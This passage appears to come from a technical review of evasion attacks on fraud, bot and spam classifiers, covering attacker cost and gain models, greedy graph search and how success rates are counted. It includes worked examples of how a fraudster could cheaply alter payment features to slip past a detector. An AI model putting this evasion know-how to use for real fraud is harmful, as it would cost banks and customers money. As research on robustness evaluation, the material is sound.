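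In preliminary experiments, Kireev and colleagues found that the hybrid attacker's results differed only marginally from a cost-bounded attacker's. They give no figures, but we would expect this result from their card-fraud prices. They used budgets of $1, $3, $10 and $30 in that setting. An attacker with $10 or less can change only the device type and email domain, for at most $0.30, and so can lose money only on payments smaller than that. An attacker with $30 can also buy a card, but can still lose money only on payments below $20.30.

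The two attackers should differ much more on the Twitter data, where the gain is the number of followers. With a budget of $1,000 per account, a cost-bounded attack succeeded on about 80% of the test accounts that the classifiers had labelled correctly. When the budget was each account's own gain, the attack succeeded on about 22%. A hybrid attacker has to stay within both limits, so it could hardly do better than 22%. The small difference that Kireev and colleagues report therefore depends on attacks being cheap compared with what they bring in, and can't be a general property of the hybrid model.

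### Applicants who want to be accepted

Research on strategic classification applies the same comparison of cost and gain to people who may not be attackers. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) give the example of a school that uses the number of books in a household to predict which children will do well. Once parents learn this, they can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

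Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between a Jury, which publishes a classifier, and a Contestant, who sees the classifier and may then change their features. The Contestant's payoff is 1 if accepted or −1 if rejected, minus the cost of any changes, so being accepted instead of rejected is worth 2. A Contestant who would otherwise be rejected makes the lowest-cost change that gets them accepted if it costs less than 2, and changes nothing if it doesn't. This is Dalvi and colleagues' rule with a gain of 2. Because the gain is the same for everyone, the rule is again equivalent to a fixed budget.

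The two sides can both gain from the same outcome. Hardt and colleagues point out that a college and a good student both benefit when the student gets in. In some earlier models of spam and intrusion detection, by contrast, whatever one side won, the other lost. The Jury aims to classify people correctly by their original features, and it chooses its classifier knowing how they will respond.

Suppose the school wants to admit children from households with at least 100 books, a book costs $10, and every family values admission at $500. If the school sets the threshold at 100, a family with 51 books will buy another 49 for $490. The school can prevent this by raising the threshold to 149. A family with 100 books will then buy 49, while a family with 99 would have to spend $500 on 50 books and so would gain nothing. The school now admits the children it wanted, but some of their families have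 to spend up to $490 on books they don't need.

Hardt and colleagues generalise this idea to costs that depend only on the difference in value between a person's starting and final positions, as with the price of additional books. They give an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal threshold under such costs, but prove that even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard for costs in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still uses their game as the standard definition.

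They also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. There the cost mostly represents lost revenue, as when a spammer removes a link or contact details that the message needs to work. This treats a change in gain as a cost, like the adjusted cost c* above. They set any negative cost to zero, so in their model changing a message can reduce its value to the spammer but never increase it.

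Research on strategic classification usually assumes that people know the classifier exactly, as *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out. Kireev and colleagues' attacker instead has to learn about it through queries.

#### Unequal gains

The school's solution works because every family values admission equally. Suppose instead that a family with 50 books values admission at $1,000 and a family with 120 books values it at $200. The school needs a threshold of at least 150 to keep the first family out and at most 139 to let the second in, so no threshold gives the right result for both.

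Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, allow for this by giving each person a separate reward, r, for receiving the positive label. The person chooses the altered features z that maximise

r × 1[h(z) = 1] − c(z; x)

where h is the classifier and x is the person's original features. The reward can be negative. For example, when officials used simple rules to decide who should have a COVID-19 test, some people without paid leave preferred not to qualify, because a positive result could cost them income.

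This model includes both kinds of attacker. If everyone wants the wrong label and values it equally, Sundaram and colleagues prove that the learning problem matches one in which each person can make any change up to a fixed cost. If everyone wants the wrong label but some value it more than others, each person has a different limit. Sundaram and colleagues call this case generalised adversarial classification and believe they were the first to consider it. It is essentially the utility-bounded attacker at breakeven, described three years before the paper by Kireev and colleagues. Kireev and colleagues add the margin and, as they note, practical attacks and defences for a wider range of classifiers.

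Unequal gains can make a classifier harder to learn. Sundaram and colleagues measure this with a version of the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible combination. A higher dimension generally means the defender needs more training examples. The researchers construct families of classifiers for which the dimension is 1 if everyone has the same gain, but can be as large as we like if gains differ.

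This doesn't happen with linear classifiers, as long as a given change costs the same for everyone and the cost behaves like a distance. With 10 features, the dimension is then at most 11, even if the gains are unequal. The defender can also efficiently find a linear classifier that makes no errors on the training data after people have responded, provided one exists and everyone who deserves rejection values acceptance at least as much as anyone who deserves acceptance does.

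Models of evasion usually satisfy this last condition by assuming that only attackers alter their inputs, which gives genuine customers a gain of zero. But real customers sometimes respond to a refusal, for instance by trying another card, and a customer may care more about completing a $300 purchase than the thief in T1 cares about $5. Sundaram and colleagues prove that when gains can vary in this way, finding a linear classifier that fits the training data can be NP-hard.

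## How attacks are found, and where classifier confidence comes in

A fraudster who can change only three features, each in one way, can try all seven combinations of changes. A record with 10 features and 20 possible values for each has about 10 trillion versions, so the attacker needs a way to search them. *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) treated evasion as a graph search, and Kireev and colleagues adapted this method to both the cost-bounded and utility-bounded attackers.

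As in Allagan and colleagues' search for phishing evasions, each node of the graph is a version of the record, and the length of each edge is the price of changing one feature. For example, a $0.10 edge leads from a flagged payment to the same payment from a new device type, and a $20 edge leads to the same payment on a new card. The price can also depend on the new value. Kireev and colleagues' conference slides show moves between four email domains at prices from $0.02 to $6.

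A program can work out each node's neighbours when it reaches that node, so the attacker doesn't need the whole graph in advance. Numeric features such as income have too many values to list, so Kireev and colleagues restrict them to a grid. A coarse grid makes the search faster, but the search may miss a cheaper evasion that lies between two grid points.

### One search for both attackers

When the gain is fixed, each attacker has a cost limit for each record, which is ε for the cost-bounded attacker and g(x) − τ for the utility-bounded one, so the same program works for both. It discards every version of the record whose cost exceeds the limit and stops when it finds one that evades the classifier.

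If the attacker can change the gain, the limit varies from node to node. Kireev and colleagues note that their search can still run. However, a search guided by the classifier's score prioritizes raising a payment's amount only when that also makes the payment look less suspicious. It could therefore stop at an evasion that earns the attacker $60 when another would have earned $300.

### The Universal Greedy algorithm

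Kireev and colleagues call their own search Universal Greedy. A greedy search takes whichever step looks best at the time, without planning ahead. This one works as follows:

1. Start from the unmodified record.
2. List every version that differs from the current one in a single feature. Leave out versions already visited and versions that cost more than the limit.
3. For each version on the list, divide the shift in score towards the attacker's target label by the price of the change.
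4. Move to the version with the highest ratio and discard the others.
5. Stop if this version evades the classifier. Otherwise, return to step 2. If the list is ever empty, the search has failed.

The table shows the search for T3, the $60 payment, with invented scores. The detector flags anything that scores above 0.5, and for simplicity each feature has only one alternative value.

| Current version | Possible change | New score | Fall in score per dollar |
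|---|---|---|---|
| Original payment (score 0.90) | device type, $0.10 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| | email domain, $0.20 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| | payment card, $20 | 0.55 | 0.0175 |
| New email domain (score 0.78) | device type, $0.10 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| | payment card, $20 | 0.42 | 0.018 |
| New email domain and device type (score 0.76) | payment card, $20 | 0.40 | 0.018 |

The search changes the email domain, then the device type and finally the card, for a total of $20.30. Changing only the email domain and the card would be enough and would cost $20.20. The search includes the device type because changing it lowers the score by more per dollar than changing the card does, even though the card has to be changed anyway.

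#### The direction of the score

Kireev and colleagues write the ranking as

s(v, t) = −(f(t) − f(v)) / c(v, t)

where v is the current version and t is the version under consideration. The search takes the lowest value of s first, so it prefers the largest rise in f per dollar. In their notation, f is the score for the positive class. The formula therefore suits an attacker who wants the positive label, such as a loan applicant if the positive label means "will repay". If the positive label means "fraud", the formula would lead a fraudster towards versions that look more fraudulent.

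Elsewhere in the same paper, Kireev and colleagues describe an alternative ranking that treats a lower f as closer to success. The two formulas can't both be right for the same attacker. The mistake is most likely in the notation rather than the experiments, because a search that moved the score the wrong way would be unlikely to have found the low-cost evasions they report. We can avoid the problem by replacing f with the score for the label the attacker wants. For a fraudster, that score is 1 − f, and a rise in 1 − f equals the fall in f that the table uses.

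### How close the search comes to the minimum cost

Allagan and colleagues used uniform-cost search to find the cheapest evasion for each phishing site. This method uses the classifier's score only to check whether a version evades. Kireev and colleagues compared it with Universal Greedy on the card-fraud data. Universal Greedy's evasions cost an average of 1.03 times the minimum against TabNet, a neural network for tabular data. Across TabNet, logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, the average ratio was 1.80 and the median was 1, but a few evasions cost more than 100 times the minimum.

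A median of 1 means that at least half of the evasions had the minimum cost. A few with very high costs can account for the higher average. If one evasion in 125 had 100 times the minimum cost and the rest had the minimum, the average would be about 1.8.

At the card-fraud prices, a ratio above 100 means that the attacker bought a new card when a new device type or email domain alone would have been enough. Kireev and colleagues don't explain how this happened, but ranking changes by the fall in score per dollar makes it possible. Suppose a payment scores 0.5005. A new device type would lower the score to 0.4995, a fall of 0.01 per dollar, and a new card would lower it to 0.1005, a fall of 0.02 per dollar. The search would choose the $20 card, although the $0.10 device type would also have got the payment through. The ranking counts the whole fall in score, including the part below 0.5, which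 doesn't help the fraudster.

A spending limit prevents some of these mistakes. If this payment were worth $5, a breakeven attacker's search would discard the card as too expensive and then find the device type. A fixed budget of $25 would not rule out the card.

#### Keeping more candidates

Universal Greedy keeps only the best candidate at each step. Kireev and colleagues also tried keeping the best 10 or 100, and report that the success rates were within a percentage point of each other. Their detailed results match this when the attacker has a spending limit. But with no limit, the search succeeded on 68% of payments when it kept one candidate, and on only 56% or 57% when it kept 10 or 100.

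The one-candidate search rose from 57% with a $30 limit to 68% with no limit, which is hard to explain. Changing all three features costs $20.30, so an attacker with no limit has no more options than one with $30. As expected, the searches that kept 10 or 100 candidates each gave the same result with and without the limit. It seems safer to rely on the results with a limit.

They also tested three other ways of ranking the candidates. When the limit was each payment's own gain, all four rankings succeeded on 55% or 56% of payments, so Universal Greedy's main advantage in this test was speed. Its success relative to the time it took was 12% to 34% higher than that of the other rankings.

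#### Searches with a guarantee

One of these alternatives was a version of A*, a standard search method that adds the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost. If the estimate is never too high, A* finds the cheapest evasion. Kireev and colleagues used the classifier's score as their estimate. The score doesn't measure cost and can easily be too high, so their version isn't guaranteed to find the cheapest evasion.

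To estimate the cost of attacking a linear classifier, Kulynych and colleagues calculated a record's distance from the decision boundary as if its features could take any value, including impossible ones. A real attacker has fewer options, so the real cost can't be lower than this estimate. Against a logistic regression model that detected Twitter bots, A* search with this estimate found the minimum-cost attack while examining up to 32 times fewer nodes than uniform-cost search.

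They also tried a greedy variant that kept only the best candidate. When the attacker only needed to change the label, every evasion it found had the minimum cost. This supports the result for Universal Greedy, but both experiments were fairly easy for a greedy search because one used a linear model and the other had only three features to change.

#### Following the gradient

Attacks on images usually follow the gradient, which shows how a small change in each input feature would affect the loss. Biggio, Corona and colleagues used a gradient-based attack to evade PDF malware detectors in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013). Projected gradient descent, the version that Mądry and colleagues popularised, takes many small steps in the direction that increases the loss. If a step goes beyond the limit, the method moves back to the nearest allowed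 point.

Following the gradient is awkward for categorical features. If Visa is encoded as (1, 0), a small step might lead to (0.8, 0.2), which doesn't represent any card, and rounding it gives Visa again. The method also needs a classifier whose score changes smoothly. The score from a set of decision trees stays flat and then jumps at each threshold, so its gradient gives no direction to follow.

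Kireev and colleagues adapted the method to use prices and valid categories, and ran it against TabNet with 100 and 1,000 steps. Universal Greedy succeeded more often and found cheaper evasions at every limit they tried. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not like for like, because no existing attack used their cost model and they had to adapt one. The graph search is slow, taking 1 to 10 seconds per record, and needs thousands of queries. A card fraudster could not run it directly against a bank, because every query would require a transaction.

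### When the attacker cares about confidence

In all of these searches, the attacker uses the score to choose which changes to try, but the score doesn't determine whether the resulting attack is worth making. The table gives invented scores for two of the flagged payments.

| Transaction | Score before | Score after | Gain | Cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.52 | 0.48 | $5 | $0.20 | $4.80 |
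| T2 | 0.95 | 0.10 | $12 | $20.10 | −$8.10 |

T2 changes the score far more than T1 does, but the fraudster loses money on it. T1 barely changes the score and earns the fraudster $4.80. A rule that accepted only attacks with a large shift in confidence would select T2 and reject T1, the profitable attack.

The score can still be a very useful guide. Kulynych and colleagues showed this with a classifier that predicts from encrypted traffic whether a person is visiting a censored website. The person can add dummy packets to disguise the visit. A greedy search that followed the classifier's score always found a disguise, and added an average of only 12 packets to recordings that averaged 1,750 packets. Adding packets at random also worked nearly every time, but needed significantly more.

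#### Requiring a confident mistake

Some attackers set a minimum confidence as a separate requirement. Kulynych and colleagues include this in their definition of success. In their Twitter experiment, a basic attack only had to make the classifier label a bot as human, while a high-confidence attack had to do so with at least 75% confidence, which means a bot score of 0.25 or less. T2 would meet this requirement, but T1 would not.

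An attacker might want a high-confidence evasion if they can't test the attack on the real classifier. They can build their own classifier, find an evasion for it and hope that it also works on the real one. Kulynych and colleagues tested their evasions of a logistic regression model on four other models trained on the same data. Depending on the model, 38% to 74% of the basic evasions worked, compared with 84% to 100% of the high-confidence ones. The researchers suggest that a basic evasion often exploits a weakness of one particular model, whereas a high-confidence evasion looks more like a real human account.

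High-confidence attacks need more changes and cost more money than basic ones. When the attacker could change any feature, the basic attack needed 2.2 changes on average and the high-confidence attack needed 3.9. Kulynych and colleagues then limited the attacker to services they found for sale online, at about $2 for a tweet or reply and $0.025 for a like or retweet. Basic evasions existed for 70% of the bot accounts, at an average minimum cost of $35.70, while high-confidence evasions existed for only 19%, at an average minimum cost of $57.60.

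These averages cover different accounts, so the $21.90 difference doesn't measure what the extra confidence cost. The 19% were probably the accounts that already looked most human, and so were cheaper than average to disguise. If so, the extra confidence cost more than $21.90 for those accounts.

A minimum confidence can apply to either kind of attacker. The cost-bounded attacker then looks for an evasion that meets this minimum and costs at most ε, while the utility-bounded attacker looks for one that meets it and has a utility of at least τ. This requirement makes success harder to achieve but doesn't change its value.

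#### When confidence is worth money

Sometimes the score affects the payoff directly. Suppose a lender uses the predicted risk of default, between 0 and 1, to set the interest rate on a one-year loan of $10,000. Each 0.01 drop in the score saves the applicant $10. The applicant can forge a payslip for $100 and wants to be at least $50 better off. The forgery is worthwhile only if it lowers the score by at least 0.15, because this saves $150.

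Here, requiring a minimum shift in confidence is the same as requiring a minimum utility. If the applicant already has a score below 0.5 and is certain to get the loan, the forgery doesn't change the label. The definitions of evasion used so far would not count it as a success, even though the applicant saves money and the lender loses it.

The score can also affect the probability that an attack succeeds. Suppose a fraudster can spend $20 to give a payment a 50% chance of getting through, or $30 for an 80% chance with a version that the fraudster's own classifier passes more confidently. If the fraudster pays these costs whether or not the attack succeeds, the expected utility is the probability of success times the gain, minus the cost. For a $100 payment, that is $30 for the cheaper version and $50 for the more expensive one.

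The extra $10 is worth spending only if the payment exceeds about $33. A fixed confidence requirement doesn't account for this, because it is the same for a $20 payment and a $2,000 one. To use expected utility instead, the fraudster has to estimate how the chance of success varies with the score, because the score is not itself that chance. In Kulynych and colleagues' experiment, evasions with at least 75% confidence on one model worked on the others between 84% and 100% of the time.

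### Ruling out an attack without a search

In Dalvi and colleagues' model, a spammer has to find the lowest-cost set of changes that gets a message past a naive Bayes filter. They proved that this problem is NP-hard in general, though it is easy if every change costs the same, because the spammer can add the most innocent-looking words first until the message gets through. When costs differ, Dalvi and colleagues round the effect of each change and build up the answer feature by feature. This took about half a second per message when cost was counted by the character, and longer for messages that looked very much like spam. They therefore wanted a quick way to recognise messages that no spammer could profitably disguise.

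The test uses log-odds, another way to express confidence. If p is the probability that a message is spam, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5 and about 2.94 when p is 0.95. Naive Bayes adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so a change removes the same amount of log-odds whatever else the spammer changes. The filter flags a message if the total exceeds a threshold, and the gap is the difference between the two. Dalvi and colleagues call the log-odds that a change removes a "gain", but they also use that word for the spammer's payoff.

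Let change i remove dᵢ log-odds at a cost of cᵢ, and let r be the highest value of dᵢ/cᵢ among all the changes available. For a flagged message x and a payoff of G for getting it through, Lemma 4.1 states that the spammer will leave x unaltered if

r < gap(x) / G

Dalvi and colleagues describe the lemma as easy to prove and leave out the proof, which takes only a few steps:

1. Suppose some set of changes gets the message through. Together, these changes must remove at least gap(x) log-odds, so Σdᵢ ≥ gap(x).
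2. No change removes more than r log-odds per unit of cost, so dᵢ ≤ r × cᵢ for each one. Adding these up gives Σdᵢ ≤ r × Σcᵢ.
3. It follows that r × Σcᵢ ≥ gap(x). Since the gap is positive, r must be positive too, and we can divide by it to get Σcᵢ ≥ gap(x) / r.
4. If r < gap(x) / G, then gap(x) / r > G. The total cost is therefore greater than G, and the spammer would lose money.

For example, suppose a message has a gap of 6 and getting it through is worth 20 units. The spammer needs a change that removes at least 0.3 log-odds per unit of cost. If the best available word removes only 0.25 per unit of cost, any disguise will cost at least 24 units, so the spammer won't disguise the message.

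The proof uses G only as an upper limit on the attack's cost, so the lemma holds for both attackers. We can replace G with ε for a cost-bounded attacker, or with g(x) − τ for a utility-bounded attacker whose gain is fixed and exceeds the margin. The ratio r is the same kind of quantity as Lowd and Meek's ratio of weight to cost.

The lemma can rule out an attack but can't show that one is worthwhile. Suppose the detector for T2 were a naive Bayes model. A score of 0.95 is a gap of 2.94 in log-odds, and the payment is worth $12, so the lemma rules out the attack only if every change removes less than about 0.245 log-odds per dollar. A new device type costs $0.10, so removing just 0.025 would put it over that limit. The new card alone doesn't get T2 through, but adding the new device type lowers the score to 0.10, so the device type must remove far more than 0.025. The lemma therefore doesn't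 rule out the attack, even though the attack loses $8.10.

It also depends on the contributions adding up. In a neural network or a set of decision trees, two changes that do little separately may do a lot together, so the best ratio for a single change does not limit what a combination can achieve. Universal Greedy uses a similar ratio on such models, but only to choose what to try next.

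## How each formulation counts a successful attack

The two attackers accept different evasions, so the same search against the same classifier can produce very different success rates. The success rate is the share of starting examples for which the attacker finds an acceptable evasion. The table gives it for the five flagged transactions, at two budgets and two margins. In each case the fraudster pays for the cheapest change that works.

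| Attacker | Successful attacks | Success rate | Amount stolen | Total profit | Profit per successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of $10 | T1 | 20% | $5 | $4.80 | $4.80 |
| Budget of $30 | T1, T2, T3, T4 | 80% | $344 | $283.50 | $70.88 |
| Margin of $0 | T1, T3, T4 | 60% | $332 | $291.60 | $97.20 |
| Margin of $50 | T4 | 20% | $267 | $247.00 | $247.00 |

With $10 the fraudster can't afford a new card, so only T1 gets through. With $30 the fraudster can make all three changes and gets everything except T5 past the detector. The breakeven fraudster succeeds less often than the one with $30, but earns $8.10 more by skipping T2.

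The first and last rows have the same success rate, but the thefts total $5 in one and $267 in the other. Profit per successful attack can also be misleading. When the margin rises from $0 to $50, it more than doubles, but the success rate falls by two-thirds and total profit falls by $44.60.

### Success rates on real data

Kireev and colleagues ran their Universal Greedy search with both kinds of limit. The table shows its success rates, averaged over logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees and TabNet, none of which was defended against evasion.

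| Dataset | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Breakeven margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | 80.24% at $1,000 | 85.35% at $10,000 | 21.63% |
| IEEECIS | 45.32% at $10 | 56.57% at $30 | 56.22% |

On TwitterBot, each follower counts as a dollar of gain and each tweet or reply costs $2. A $1,000 budget therefore buys 500 tweets or replies, while a breakeven attacker with a 30-follower account would stop at 15. The success rate is 80.24% with the $1,000 budget and 21.63% at breakeven, so for at least 58.61% of the accounts, the search found an evasion within $1,000 but none within the account's own gain. These accounts make up nearly three-quarters of the successes at $1,000, and the attacker would have lost money on all of them unless the search missed cheaper evasions.

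The breakeven figure also depends on the assumed value of a follower. If a follower were worth $10, every account's limit would be ten times higher and more attacks would break even. The success rates at $1,000 and $10,000 would stay the same because they don't depend on the attacker's gain.

On IEEECIS, the success rate rises by 11.25 percentage points when the budget increases from $10 to $30, because the larger budget also covers a new card. The breakeven attacker does almost as well as the attacker with $30, because a $20 card is worth buying for most payments that need one. Only about 0.35% of the payments are like T2, where the attack works but costs more than it brings in. Searches that kept 10 or 100 candidates at each step gave almost exactly the same difference.

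Counting successes at $30 or at breakeven therefore makes little difference on IEEECIS, but on TwitterBot the choice between a $1,000 budget and breakeven changes the result by a factor of almost four.

These averages combine very different classifiers. On IEEECIS, close to 100% of attacks on TabNet succeeded, while the rate for logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower. But logistic regression was right only 62% of the time before any attack, compared with 77% for TabNet.

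### Which starting examples count

A fraud that the detector already misses needs no disguise. Kireev and colleagues therefore describe the success rate as the proportion of correctly classified test examples from which the attack succeeds. Their formula is slightly different:

Pr[F(A(x, y)) ≠ y and F(x) = y]

Here A(x, y) is the altered version that the search returns. The formula gives a joint probability, the share of all test examples that the classifier labels correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. To match the description, we have to divide it by Pr[F(x) = y], the share labeled correctly before the attack, which gives a conditional probability.

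Suppose we test two invented detectors on the same 1,000 fraudulent payments.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged before the attack | 770 | 500 |
| Flagged at first, but evade after changes | 385 | 300 |
| Success rate by the formula (joint) | 38.5% | 30% |
| Success rate by the description (conditional) | 50% | 60% |
| Frauds that get through in total | 615 | 800 |

Detector B scores as safer on the joint measure only because it flags fewer frauds before the attack. The conditional measure ranks the two detectors correctly here, but it can still give a poor detector a good score, such as one that flags only the 100 most blatant frauds and is hard to evade on those. A reader also needs to know the accuracy before the attack.

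The published figures seem to be conditional. A joint rate can't exceed the classifier's accuracy on the same examples, but the success rate at $10,000 was 85.35% and the undefended TwitterBot classifiers had an average accuracy of only 77.5%. The only other explanation is that Kireev and colleagues attacked a subset, such as the bots alone, on which the classifiers were more accurate.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, attack only the class that matters in each dataset, such as phishing links or botnet traffic, and only the examples that the model gets right. They count an attack as a failure if it produces an impossible record. They report robust accuracy, the share of examples that the model still labels correctly.

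In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful whenever it changes a record's label. This includes genuine payments that become flagged, though no fraudster would profit from them. One of their attacks changed the labels of 93.7 valid IEEECIS records per run, averaged over three runs. Given how they split the data, each test set should hold about 11,800 payments, of which roughly 413 are fraudulent. The attack therefore succeeded on about 0.8% of all payments, or about 23% of the fraudulent ones if every changed record was fraudulent.

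### Counting only valid records

Zeng and colleagues also show how much the count depends on when the evaluator checks that a record is valid. In their Lending Club data, the monthly instalment on a loan must match the amount, interest rate and term. They first attacked a neural network without enforcing this rule and discarded the invalid records afterwards, which left an average of 3.7 successful attacks. When they corrected the instalment after each step of the attack, 2,071 valid attacks succeeded. When they also stopped the attack from altering features outside the borrower's control, the number rose to 2,832.3.

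The restricted attack had more valid successes, despite having fewer options, because it changed about as many labels as the other attack and all of its records were valid. The other attack's 2,071 valid successes were 73.2% of its label changes, which puts its total at about 2,829.

On IEEECIS, the same restriction had the opposite effect, reducing the number of valid successes from 93.7 to 4.3. The attack had relied on features that a fraudster could not alter. The share of label changes that were valid, which Zeng and colleagues call the filtered success rate, also rose from 47.4% to 100%. This rate can look alarming even when hardly any successful attacks remain.

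These attacks only had to stay within a distance limit. Zeng and colleagues leave budgets based on money or profit to future work, so their counts include attacks that no fraudster could afford or would want to make.

### Average cost and average profit

Kireev and colleagues use two other metrics, the average cost and average utility of successful attacks. In their conference slides, they call success rate the main metric for a cost-bounded attacker and propose average utility for a utility-bounded one.

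Both averages depend on which attacks succeed. In the five-transaction example, raising the budget from $10 to $30 raises the average cost of a successful attack from $0.20 to $15.13. The average rises because the fraudster can now afford more expensive attacks, even though no transaction has become harder to disguise.

Average utility can rise when a detector improves. Suppose a new detector also stops T1 and T3, whatever the fraudster does. The breakeven fraudster then succeeds only on T4, so the average profit per success rises from $97.20 to $247, although total profit falls.

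Multiplying the average profit by the success rate gives the profit per starting example, which avoids this problem. That profit falls from 60% × $97.20 = $58.32 to 20% × $247 = $49.40.

Kireev and colleagues may have plotted something closer to this second figure. For utility-bounded attacks on loan applications, they report average utilities between $200,000 and $400,000, with margins of up to at least $800,000. An attack that succeeds at an $800,000 margin earns at least $800,000, so the average over successful attacks at that margin can't be lower. Their figures would make sense if they had counted each failed attempt as a profit of zero. They don't say that they did, which makes their dollar figures hard to compare with those from other studies.

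### Curves over the budget and the margin

A success rate at a single budget can be misleading when many attacks cost about the same. For the five transactions, a budget of $19 gives a success rate of 20% and a budget of $21 gives 80%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting the success rate against the budget, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) treats such a curve as the main tool for judging robustness. Both works deal with distances, but the method carries over to costs. For a cost-bounded attacker, the curve is

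S(ε) = share of starting examples with m(x) ≤ ε

where m(x) is the minimum evasion cost. An evaluator who knows m(x) for every starting example can draw the whole curve at once. With an attack that needs a fixed budget, the evaluator has to repeat it at each budget or search for the lowest budget that works on each example.

A utility-bounded attacker has a similar curve over the margin. If the gain is fixed, it is

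P(τ) = share of starting examples with g(x) − m(x) ≥ τ

The table gives both curves for the five transactions.

| Budget | Success rate | Margin | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| under $0.20 | 0% | $0 to $4.80 | 60% |
| $0.20 to $19.99 | 20% | $4.81 to $39.80 | 40% |
| $20.00 to $20.09 | 40% | $39.81 to $247.00 | 20% |
| $20.10 to $20.19 | 60% | over $247.00 | 0% |
| $20.20 or more | 80% | | |

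#### What the areas measure

The area under the margin curve is the profit per starting example for a breakeven attacker who always finds the cheapest evasion. T3 would earn the fraudster $39.80, so it counts as a success at every margin from $0 to $39.80. It is one of five transactions, so it adds $39.80 / 5 to the area. T1 and T4 add $4.80 / 5 and $247 / 5, for a total of $291.60 / 5 = $58.32.

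For the budget curve, the useful area is between the curve and 100%. T3 resists every budget below $20.20, so it adds $20.20 / 5 to the area. T5 resists every budget, so we have to choose a maximum budget. If we choose $30, T5 adds $30 / 5 and the whole area is $18.10. This is the average minimum evasion cost, with anything above $30 counted as $30. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses the same area to compare attacks on one model, where a smaller area means a more effective attack.

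The first area is in dollars earned and the second in dollars spent. A detector can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, if T4 were worth $2,670 instead of $267, the area above the budget curve would still be $18.10, but the fraudster's profit per starting example would rise to $538.92.

#### Targets that are not worth attacking

The margin curve would slope downwards even if the classifier stopped nothing. At a margin of $800,000, a fraudulent application for a $400,000 loan can't count as a success, even if the applicant gets the loan after a change that costs $0.10. A low success rate at a high margin may therefore reflect the size of the loans more than the performance of the classifier.

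An evaluator can separate the two by also plotting the share of targets worth attacking, which are the starting examples whose gain covers the margin plus the cost of the cheapest available change. In the card example, the cheapest change is to the device type, which costs $0.10, so at a margin of $50 a payment must be worth at least $50.10. T3, T4 and T5 qualify, which is 60% of the transactions, and the fraudster succeeds on one of them.

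The success rate at that margin is therefore 20% of all flagged transactions but 33% of those worth attacking. The first figure is more useful to a bank measuring its exposure. The second is better for comparing detectors tested on datasets with different mixes of large and small payments.

### Weighting successes by value

In their slides, Kireev and colleagues compare a $267 payment with a $28 payment that has the same card type, email domain and billing country. Suppose one detector stops only the larger payment and another stops only the smaller. Attackers succeed half the time against each detector, but they get $28 past the first and $267 past the second. In the slides, a new card costs $20, a new email domain $0.50 and a new country $14. A fraudster who needs all three would make $232.50 on the larger payment and lose $6.50 on the smaller.

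A defender can take this into account by weighting each starting example by its gain:

value-weighted success = (total gain of the starting examples attacked successfully) / (total gain of all starting examples)

The five transactions are worth $1,244 in total. The ordinary success rate is 20% with either a $10 budget or a $50 margin, but the fraudster succeeds on 0.4% of the total value with the $10 budget and 21.5% with the $50 margin. The share of value is 27.7% with the $30 budget and 26.7% with the breakeven margin.

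This measure is closer to the victim's loss than to the attacker's profit, since it doesn't subtract the attacker's costs. It is also sensitive to a few large examples. T5 alone accounts for 72% of the value, so if the detector missed only T5, the attack's value-weighted success rate would be 72% and its ordinary success rate 20%. On a small test set, the result could depend almost entirely on whether the sample happened to include such a large payment.

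Kireev and colleagues don't report value-weighted success. On TwitterBot it would probably be well above 21.63% at breakeven, because an attacker with more followers to gain can spend more, so should succeed more often on the most valuable accounts.

### When the search stops improving

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises that an attack with no limit should always reach 100% success, and that a lower rate means the evaluator applied the attack incorrectly. This makes sense for images, where such an attacker can replace the whole picture. The card fraudster can't do that, so the budget curve for the five transactions correctly levels off at 80%.

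A curve can also level off because the search stops finding evasions, even though more exist. Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks*. They attacked models that detect intrusions in traffic from internet-connected devices and keep learning as new data arrives. Each changed feature costs one unit, and the budget is a fraction of the number of features, from 0 to 1.

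The attack tries moving one feature at a time up or down by 20% of its range. It keeps a change only if the model's label goes from right to wrong, and after that no further change can improve the result. It discards any change that doesn't alter the label by itself and never tries that change together with another. Every evasion it finds therefore costs exactly one unit.

The attack had no effect on leveraging bagging, an ordinary ensemble, at a budget of 0.05, which was too small to allow even one change. At 0.10 it reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 83.4%, and accuracy remained at that level up to a budget of 1.00, which let the attacker change every feature. Accuracy for a second ensemble, streaming random patches, fell from 99.4% to 91.4% and stayed there.

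The same kind of search would find the evasions for T1 and T4 but miss those for T2 and T3, which need two changes each. It would give a success rate of 40% at any budget of $20 or more, but the true rate at $30 is 80%.

Nwokoye and colleagues acknowledge that the plateau reflects a limited search and doesn't prove that the models are robust. They still cite accuracy at the highest budget as evidence of resilience, although testing at a budget of 1.00 adds nothing to testing at 0.10. They also measured these accuracies on records the models were trained on, so accuracy may be lower on new traffic.

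The "utility" in their title does not affect what they count as a success either. Their attack model includes no gain or margin, and they do not check whether the altered traffic would still do what the intruder wants. Their results describe a cost-bounded attacker, with cost measured by the number of features changed and limited to one.

An evaluator can test for this problem by running a more thorough search on a sample of the starting examples. If that search finds many more evasions at high budgets, the plateau came from the weaker search. Kireev and colleagues made a similar comparison between Universal Greedy and a search for the cheapest evasion.

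### Random changes as a control

A high success rate doesn't necessarily mean the attack is sophisticated. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) compared an optimised attack with random noise of the same size. A tabular foundation model is trained in advance on many tables, then classifies a new record using labelled examples supplied with that record, without further training.

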